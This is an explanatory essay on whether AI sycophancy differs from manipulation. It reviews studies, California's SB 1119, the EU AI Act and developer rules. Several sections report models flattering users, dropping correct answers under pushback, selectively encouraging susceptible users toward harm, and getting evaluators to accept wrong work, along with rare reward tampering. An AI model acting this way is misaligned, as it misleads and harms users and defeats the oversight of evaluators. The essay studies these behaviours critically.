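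The models adjust to the person and give way most to people who don't want to hear that they are wrong, which is what tailored praise would look like in real products. However, the experiment didn't vary whether agreement would win approval, so the models may have been treating the profile as evidence about the topic or picking up cues in the wording. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told newer models that the user would never see the answer, the models gave way about as often. The profiles were also synthetic, and each model wrote only one reply.

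Pushback has a large effect too. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, whether hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted whatever they answered. The models dropped a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. This is plainly sycophancy in the current sense, but it is weak evidence of anything more. DeepSeek V3, which gave way most, was right in only 51.5% of its first answers, so there was little reason to favor its answer over the user's. The figures are also hard to reconcile. On average the models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one in 6.1%, which should have lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a loss of 6.3. To explain this, the models' first answers would have had to differ a good deal between conditions.

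### Why a shared path doesn't make them the same kind of thing

There is fairly good evidence that sycophancy and targeted manipulation can share a cause. Rewards based on approval can increase sycophancy, selective encouragement and convincing errors, though approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy and some raters barely reward it. But a shared cause doesn't show that sycophancy is a mild form of manipulation, because one cause can have effects of quite different kinds.

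A gradual transition seems to be stronger evidence that sycophancy and targeted manipulation are the same thing, because it is hard to say at which step one would have turned into the other. Suppose an assistant at first flatters 10% of susceptible users and 10% of everyone else. Training gradually raises the figure for susceptible users to 95% but leaves the other at 10%, so the gap between the two groups grows from 0 to 85 points. A different assistant that flatters 95% of both groups flatters far more people, but its gap is 0, the same as the first assistant's at the start.

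If manipulation requires selecting whom to influence, the second assistant isn't even slightly manipulative, because it doesn't select anyone, and flattering the remaining 5% wouldn't change that. The first assistant's behaviour changed smoothly because training gradually made it more selective, which more flattery would not have done. The same reasoning applies to planning or to a model of the target's beliefs, if training can build these up gradually.

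Sameness in kind doesn't require a common cause either, since an assistant could learn the same scheme from novels or from ratings.

Without a definition of manipulation, the experiments can't settle whether it differs in kind from sycophancy. If manipulation means causing false beliefs, then caving, selective encouragement and Wen's convincing errors differ only in degree, even if each has a different cause. If it means using a model of the particular target, then Williams's experiment shows that training can produce manipulation, while uniform flattery doesn't qualify. On that second definition, people who say that sycophancy becomes manipulation only when something new is added are right, but they are wrong if they think developers would have to add it on purpose.

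### Is manipulation of evaluators rare?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode describes sycophantic models as tailoring responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". In that sense, sycophancy is itself a way of gaming evaluators, and every chatbot that flatters people does it. Anyone who reserves "gaming evaluators" for models that tamper with their rewards will conclude that it almost never happens. The studies' figures differ widely depending on which behavior is counted.

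| What one counts | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward | Very rare, even after training designed to encourage it (Denison and colleagues) |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | At most 2% of conversations if 2% of users are susceptible (Williams and colleagues) |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | 13–27.5% of trials (Jittham) |
| Agreeing when the claim calls for correction | 0.18–47.88% of messages, depending on the model (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
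| Getting evaluators to accept wrong work | 47.9–70.2% of wrong work after RLHF, 29.6–46.7% before (Wen and colleagues) |

These percentages have different denominators, so they don't estimate a single underlying rate. Only the figures for caving and inappropriate agreement come from models that companies had released and the researchers didn't train further. In those two studies, the users the models gave way to weren't strictly evaluators, because nobody's ratings fed back into training. Calling the models' agreement a way of gaming evaluators therefore requires assuming that the models learned to agree because evaluators liked it.

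*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* reports that, even under a single definition, manipulation rates varied widely with the prompt and the scenario. The highest rates required instructions that explicitly permitted manipulation, which are unusual in real products. The model that manipulated most in one task did not reliably do so in another. Measurements of sycophancy also vary. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues note that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation in personal advice.

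Averages are especially misleading when a model is selective. If the model in Williams's experiment encouraged every susceptible user to do something harmful and treated everyone else well, an auditor who sampled conversations at random would find a problem in about 2 out of 100. She might call the problem rare, even though it affected every susceptible user. To find targeted manipulation, she would have to compare how the model treats different kinds of users, which requires some idea in advance of which users to compare.

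## Whether manipulative methods and effects go together

An auditor looking for manipulation could count the guilt trips and scare tactics in a chatbot's replies, or she could measure how the replies affect readers. If manipulative methods reliably produced the effects people worry about, she would flag the same chatbots either way, and it would matter little whether she defined manipulation by process or by outcome. If methods and effects don't reliably occur together, she has to decide which to look for.

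### An experiment that measured both

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured methods and effects with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investing and health supplements.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups talked for at least five turns to a model whose prompt gave it the covert goal of winning them over to one side. In the *explicit steering* group, the prompt also instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the *non-explicit steering* group, the prompt instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The third group used no AI and read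 cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The researchers measured the method by counting eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

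To measure the effect on beliefs, the study counted how many people who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it (from 60 to 80, say), and how many who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentages, calculated from the study's counts.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
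| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investing: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investing: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did. It used manipulative cues more than three times as often in one AI group as in the other, but the two groups' results did not differ significantly, so the extra cues had little or no effect.

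The results on the other subjects were less clear. On investing, explicit steering strengthened significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering but did not flip significantly more. On health, it both strengthened and flipped more beliefs than non-explicit steering, which strengthened fewer than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

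People's actions varied less than their beliefs. Explicit and non-explicit steering did not differ significantly on any of the six measures of action. Both AI groups were more willing than the card group to stake a bonus on their investment plan (62% and 60%, compared with 52%) and to sign a petition (40% and 39%, compared with 34%).

### How much the missing difference shows

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The explicitly steered group had the higher rate in all twelve comparisons with the other AI group, across beliefs and actions, though these results are not independent because the same people supplied several of them. For flipped beliefs about policy, the data are compatible with both no gap and a true gap of nearly 10 percentage points.

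The model also used some cues without being told to, so the experiment compared more cues with fewer rather than with none. If every conversation had five replies and cues fell at random among them, 84% of the explicitly steered conversations would contain at least one cue, against 37% of the others. If seeing a cue raised a person's chance of changing sides by 10 percentage points, the two groups would then differ by only about 5 points. With roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment would miss a gap that size more often than not.

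Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more often in the policy conversations that contained particular cues. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources were associated with more change in belief, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. No cue was significantly associated with action. The model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't show that appeals to guilt made people less likely to change their minds.

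Errors in detecting the cues could also hide a real connection. The language model used to detect them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult ones it matched human labels only 57% of the time. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. This is awkward for process-based definitions in general, which are supposed to let an investigator find manipulation by reading the transcript. Here, people reading the same transcripts could hardly agree on what was in them.

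The effects depended heavily on the participants' country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about health and policy, even though the conversations and cards strengthened fewer of their beliefs on those subjects. Changes in belief and action therefore did not always occur together, and neither did manipulative methods and effects, so an outcome-based definition has to specify which effect it refers to.

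### What the eight cues leave out

Both AI groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, both conditions were manipulative, so their similar effects are unsurprising. The policy result shows only that adding tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear to covert advocacy made little detectable difference.

The prompt gave the model its goal, so the 8.8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model manipulates people of its own accord. The researchers also ran policy conversations with simulated users, and in some of these the prompt only asked the model to help the user decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of replies in those conversations, compared with 22.3% and 64.5% when the model had a covert goal.

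The eight cues do not include flattery, which El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy lists under a different mechanism. A chatbot could be sycophantic in ordinary ways, such as calling every draft excellent or giving way whenever a user objected, and still score zero on the instrument. The assistant in the planned flattery case could also score zero, unless it frightened the manager or made her feel guilty as well.

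### Effects without any attempt to persuade

Sycophantic replies can change people's judgement even when nobody has told the model to argue for a position. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or proposed to do. The paper's headline result is that the models did so "49% more often than humans".

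Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that models were 49 percent more likely than people to endorse a user's actions, but the figure appears to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, at about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, against 0% for the community. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. If the 48 were a relative increase, the models would have endorsed only 58% of the actions on general advice, but The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate.

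Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they were at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being right were 43% and 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the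 rest.

People also trusted the sycophantic model more, by 6 to 9% depending on the measure, and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. They judged the dispute the same way whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether or not they thought a human had written it.

The experiments lacked a neutral comparison, which is an important gap. Every participant received either validation or disapproval, so a one-point difference could mean that validation raised scores, that criticism lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that they tried neutral replies, but that people often took them as approval.

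Nobody counted Akbulut's eight cues in these replies either. Taking someone's side in a quarrel can easily lead to blaming the other person unfairly, which might count as maligning. But the researchers varied agreement, which isn't one of the eight cues. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have worked partly through omission.

### Validation and one-sided facts

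A sycophantic reply usually both makes the user feel good about her view and gives her material to support it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in the last of three experiments, which together had 3,285 participants.

In the first two experiments, people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that supported their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The supportive chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one did the opposite. People also had a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy after talking with the supportive chatbot.

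*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study's third experiment, which divided the supportive and challenging chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in attitudes, while validation was mainly responsible for how much people enjoyed the conversation. In January 2026, the study was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

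This is the reverse of what one might expect. The part of sycophancy that looks most like a manipulator's flattery was pleasant but did little to change political attitudes, and the part that did change them looks more like argument. Validation may still matter indirectly, if people come back for the compliments and get another helping of one-sided facts. (Cheng's disputes were also a different kind of question, since there the user's own conduct was at issue and approval of it was most of what the reply had to offer.)

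### Sycophancy without the expected effect

Sycophancy doesn't always push people further in the direction they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

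The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version, which was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, reduced this convergence but didn't push choices significantly further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

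Their explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered, and that this outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made people more accurate. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and Rathje both report that people prefer sycophancy. This may be because people want some validation but not an unlimited amount.

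These results contradict Cheng's less directly than they seem to. In both studies, people who got more sycophancy stayed closer to their original view than people who got less. But the baselines differ. A sycophantic chatbot may do harm compared with a frank adviser but some good compared with no adviser. Most of the tasks also had little to do with the participant's own behaviour, and a single conversation may not show the effects of long use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

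### Two readings of the gap

Someone who defines manipulation by its effects can say that the auditor who counted cues measured the wrong thing. She would have rated the explicitly steered model more than three times as bad as the other on policy, even though the two changed about as many minds. She would also have passed a chatbot that leaves people more certain they are in the right and less willing to apologise. On this view, sycophancy counts as manipulation because it does the kind of harm that makes manipulation a concern, even without threats or guilt trips.

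Defenders of process-based definitions have a good answer to part of this, which is that a change of mind is not in itself harmful. People who talked to Gemini about investing may have changed their plans because they now understood the difference between the two funds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

They can also say that the list of cues was too short. Leaving out the other person's side of a quarrel directs attention away from something relevant, which several process-based accounts count as a manipulative method. One-sidedness alone can't be enough, since a barrister who argues only her client's case isn't accused of manipulating the jury, which knows whose side she is on. But Rathje's participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. One-sided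 evidence that people mistake for a neutral assessment could plausibly be added to the list, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have any aim.

With that addition, methods and effects go together better than they do with the eight cues alone. But if researchers add whatever turns out to change people's minds and drop whatever doesn't, the definition will track effects even though it is presented as a definition of methods. Each addition needs a reason that would hold even if the method didn't work, such as that it hides something the person would need to judge for herself.

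Manipulative methods can also fail. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an investor that an offer closes at midnight, and she checks the date and isn't fooled. Her beliefs and savings are unchanged, but she still has grounds for complaint, because the chatbot tried to get around her judgement. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does this kind of harm, whatever its outcome. If they are right, guilt trips are objectionable even when they don't work, and the policy result doesn't count against a process-based definition.

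The reply is strongest when someone was trying to manipulate. In the steered conversations, a person wrote a prompt telling the model to win people over and hide that it was doing so. Planned flattery that fails to impress the manager is objectionable for the same reason. It is harder to say who has wronged a writer who has long ignored her assistant's praise for every draft. She may reasonably feel that she was owed an honest opinion, but she can complain that the feedback was dishonest or useless without claiming that anything tried to manipulate her.

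## Which definitions laws and developers' rules use

A legislature could protect that writer without deciding whether she had been manipulated, for instance by banning excessive praise. Lawmakers and developers need definitions for particular purposes, such as punishing someone, keeping a product off the market, or testing or training a model, and a definition that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

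One reason is that mistakes matter more for some purposes than for others. Suppose 10 of 200 chatbots manipulate their users, and a test flags 9 of those 10 along with 19 of the 190 harmless ones. About two thirds of the 28 flagged chatbots are then harmless. A developer could still use the test to decide which models to examine more closely, but a regulator could hardly ban all 28, and no court should convict anyone on such evidence.

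### California's rule on flattery

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a law on flattery by chatbots, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Most of its protections are for children and take effect in July 2027.

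The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the bill, as it stood on 25 June, which defined sycophancy by its effects. A response was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was "excessively sycophantic" if it was also "likely to have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy", decision-making or choice. Operators would have had to prevent only excessively sycophantic responses.

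The second test comes almost word for word from California's definition of a "dark pattern", a design that impairs users' choices. The bill therefore defined excessive sycophancy by an effect, impaired autonomy, that many people also use to define manipulation. This definition puts the two on one scale, according to how much they impair autonomy. Because the bill said "purpose or effect", nobody had to prove that the effect was intended.

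The enacted law omits that definition. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records amendments on 17 and 28 August, so legislators must have removed the definition on one of those dates. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This wording doesn't mention engagement, autonomy or any other effect on the child.

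The change makes a difference to the four cases. The table assumes that each user is a child talking to a companion chatbot.

| | June version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Caving | Probably not covered, since a belief about a date isn't a preference or desire | Not covered, since agreeing isn't praise |
| Uniform praise | Covered if it serves engagement and is likely to impair the child's choices | Covered whenever the work doesn't deserve the praise |
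| Tailored praise | The same, though the effect on engagement is probably easier to show | Covered for the children it flatters |
| Planned flattery | Doubtful, because the assistant wants access to files and not engagement | Covered, whatever the assistant wants |

The enacted rule is easier to apply, because an investigator can compare the praise with the work and doesn't have to measure anyone's autonomy. It also targets behaviour that most researchers would call sycophantic, since unwarranted praise scored high in the survey by Ye and colleagues. But it omits the item the surveyed experts rated highest, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The rule would not apply to a chatbot that told a child her wrong answers were right without also complimenting her.

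Flattery is one of fourteen kinds of conduct on the law's list, and several of the others look more like what people usually call manipulation. Operators must take measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming a special relationship with the child, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The list doesn't use the word "manipulation", so legislators didn't have to decide whether flattery belongs under it. The law still uses the old autonomy test in its definition of a dark pattern, but it bans dark patterns only in the design of the required features and controls. The ban would apply to a parental control that is deliberately hard to find, but not to what the chatbot says.

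Other parts of the law use different tests, based on harm or the operator's intention. Before releasing a chatbot, an operator has to assess the risk of foreseeable harm to children. A child can sue over excessive flattery only after suffering actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. The higher maximum depends on the operator's intention, so a prosecutor doesn't have to establish whether the chatbot was trying to do anything.

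SB 1119's counterpart, AB 2023, moved to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). New York's legislature took another approach in A10379, a bill on chatbots for minors. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a supporter's fact sheet on the bill as it stood in May, describes a ban on features that "simulate companionship through personification" and emotional engagement, among other means. On this description, a chatbot could be unlawful for minors because of how it presents itself, even if it never flattered anyone. Legislators amended the bill again on 1 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that both houses then passed it and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul.

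### The European Union's ban

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, does use the word "manipulative". Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
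3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban combines several kinds of definition. One condition, impairing an informed decision, concerns the process, while two others, a changed decision and significant harm, concern outcomes. The third condition also needs a baseline, like most outcome-based definitions.

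The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, but it applies only to the technique. The phrase "the objective, or the effect" applies to the distortion that results, so the distortion doesn't have to be intended. For example, a company might deliberately build a chatbot that works on users' loneliness to keep them talking, and some of them might give up their medication as a result. The technique was purposeful even though nobody wanted that outcome. The Act's preamble also states that the provider doesn't have to intend significant harm.

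The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it, for instance because human raters approved of them. On this reading, "purposefully" means something close to what Klenk calls a function. An assistant that praises every draft because praise earned high ratings could meet the first condition, even though it has no intention at run time.

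Most sycophancy would still be lawful because of the fourth condition, significant harm. Wrongly agreeing that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 does no significant harm, but agreeing with a user's mistake about a drug dose might. Planned flattery might also be lawful, if the assistant does nothing harmful with the manager's files. The harm condition narrows the ban, as the requirement of intention narrows many philosophers' definitions. Regulators can therefore interpret "manipulative" fairly broadly without banning compliments.

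In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft that the European Parliament adopted that June, and most of their objections also apply to the final wording. They objected that the draft left key terms undefined and protected only people's behaviour. Since preferences shape behaviour, a system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does much later. For example, an assistant could, over several weeks, make a user crave praise without causing any particular decision that a regulator could point to. They proposed banning the distortion of preferences as well.

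They define "purposefully manipulative" using three of Carroll and colleagues' axes (incentives, intent and covertness), leaving out harm, which the draft already required. They concede that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, since some manipulation is open.

Their intent condition is a bigger problem for a ban. A regulator would have to show that the system aimed at an outcome, which is difficult even for researchers with full access to a model. The ban would not cover assistants that flatter users without such an aim, however much harm they did. Including preferences would widen the ban, while requiring intent could make it very hard to enforce. Requiring intent makes more sense for a researcher who wants to predict what a model will do next.

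Krook raises a different problem: a chatbot may cause harm over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. For example, it might reinforce a depressed user's negative feelings a little every day. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts that it will prevent this kind. The user would have to connect her worsening health to a technique and to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and neither may be visible in any single conversation. Telling her that she is talking to an AI may not help much, because such labels can increase people's trust in a system, according to evidence Krook cites.

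### Market manipulation

Financial regulators faced the question of whether manipulation requires intent long before chatbots existed. Suppose a trading algorithm that nobody programmed to mislead other traders learns to make money by placing large buy orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Other traders see the orders, think demand is rising, and pay more.

Roughly, US law requires intent for market manipulation and UK law doesn't, but the US standard varies by market. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits creating the appearance of active trading in a security "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale" of it by others. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court read "manipulative" to imply intentional conduct designed to deceive investors. But in commodities markets, a federal rule from 2011 also covers people who mislead others recklessly.

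The UK has both civil and criminal rules on market manipulation. Under the civil rules, which it kept from EU law after Brexit, trades or orders can be market manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, creating a misleading impression of the market is a crime only if the person intended to create that impression and other conditions are met. Someone can go to prison for the crime, while breaking the civil rules leads to fines and other regulatory penalties.

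So one country uses two definitions of market manipulation, and only the one that can lead to prison requires intent. This is a useful model for AI systems. A regulator could order a company to change an assistant whose praise regularly misleads users, and leave the managers' intent to a court deciding whether to punish them.

The comparison has limits. A signal about demand is misleading if the demand doesn't exist, and the exchange has records of the orders. Whether praise is misleading depends on how good the draft is, and competent editors may disagree about that. Purpose can also matter under the UK's civil rules, since a trader can sometimes escape liability by showing that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A developer might similarly argue that its assistant's warmth was meant to encourage beginners, and a regulator would then have to consider purpose.

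### What developers tell their models

Developers write definitions to shape how a model behaves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. The constitution gives a practical test for this process-based rule. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution separately tells Claude not to be sycophantic or flatter people. This instruction applies even to praise that bypasses nobody's reasoning, such as a compliment the recipient sees through at once.

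OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also has separate rules for manipulation and sycophancy. One forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists psychological manipulation as a way of doing so. This is close to an intention-based definition, and planned flattery clearly breaks the rule. Another forbids sycophancy. Under that rule, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with the user's phrasing.

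This second rule is much easier to use in training because nobody has to find out whether the model has an agenda. A developer can ask when the Berlin Wall fell twice, once neutrally and once with "surely it was 1991", and penalise the model if the date changes. But the comparison won't catch an assistant that praises every draft, because its answer stays the same however the writer describes her work. To catch that, a developer has to compare the assistant's verdicts on good and bad drafts. Ye and colleagues warn that model specifications tied to one set of sycophantic behaviours leave others unaddressed.

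Both companies treat manipulation and sycophancy as separate faults. They can do this without holding that the two differ in kind, since rules can overlap. A model that flattered a lonely user to keep her from logging off could break both of Anthropic's rules with one reply. Separate rules are still useful to a developer, because a model that stopped pursuing hidden agendas might keep agreeing with everyone.

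Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A version published in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where one would expect severe harm on a large scale. The threshold concerns what a model could do, particularly if someone misused it, and doesn't cover sycophancy. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, similarly describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

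Measuring how well a model can manipulate people requires a different experiment from measuring whether it habitually flatters them. In the first, researchers have to give the model a reason to manipulate, such as the covert goal that Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini. In the second, they should give it no such instruction. A weak model that praises everything would show little ability to manipulate in the first experiment but would flatter people in the second. A very persuasive model that is honest in ordinary use might manipulate people effectively in the first and not flatter them in the second.

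### When a definition leaves its job

A drawback of choosing definitions by their use is that results obtained under one definition tend to get quoted under another. The California committee's analysis quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told several AI developers that "Sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy. Some of the letter's other examples of dark patterns, including anthropomorphization and harmful content generation, closely resemble categories in the *DarkBench* benchmark.

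In that benchmark, even slight dishonesty can count as sycophancy, whereas under California law a dark pattern must have a *substantial* effect on people's autonomy or choices. The low threshold is sensible for a developer who wants early warning of a problem. But a flagged conversation may not have substantially impaired anyone's choices, and a prosecutor would need evidence about users to show that it had.

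Quoting a result out of context can also make a company look better than it should. A developer using a threshold for harmful manipulation like Google DeepMind's could truthfully announce that its new model is well below it, even if the model powers a companion chatbot that praises every child's homework as brilliant. From July 2027, California could fine the chatbot's operator if it had taken no reasonable measures to prevent the flattery.
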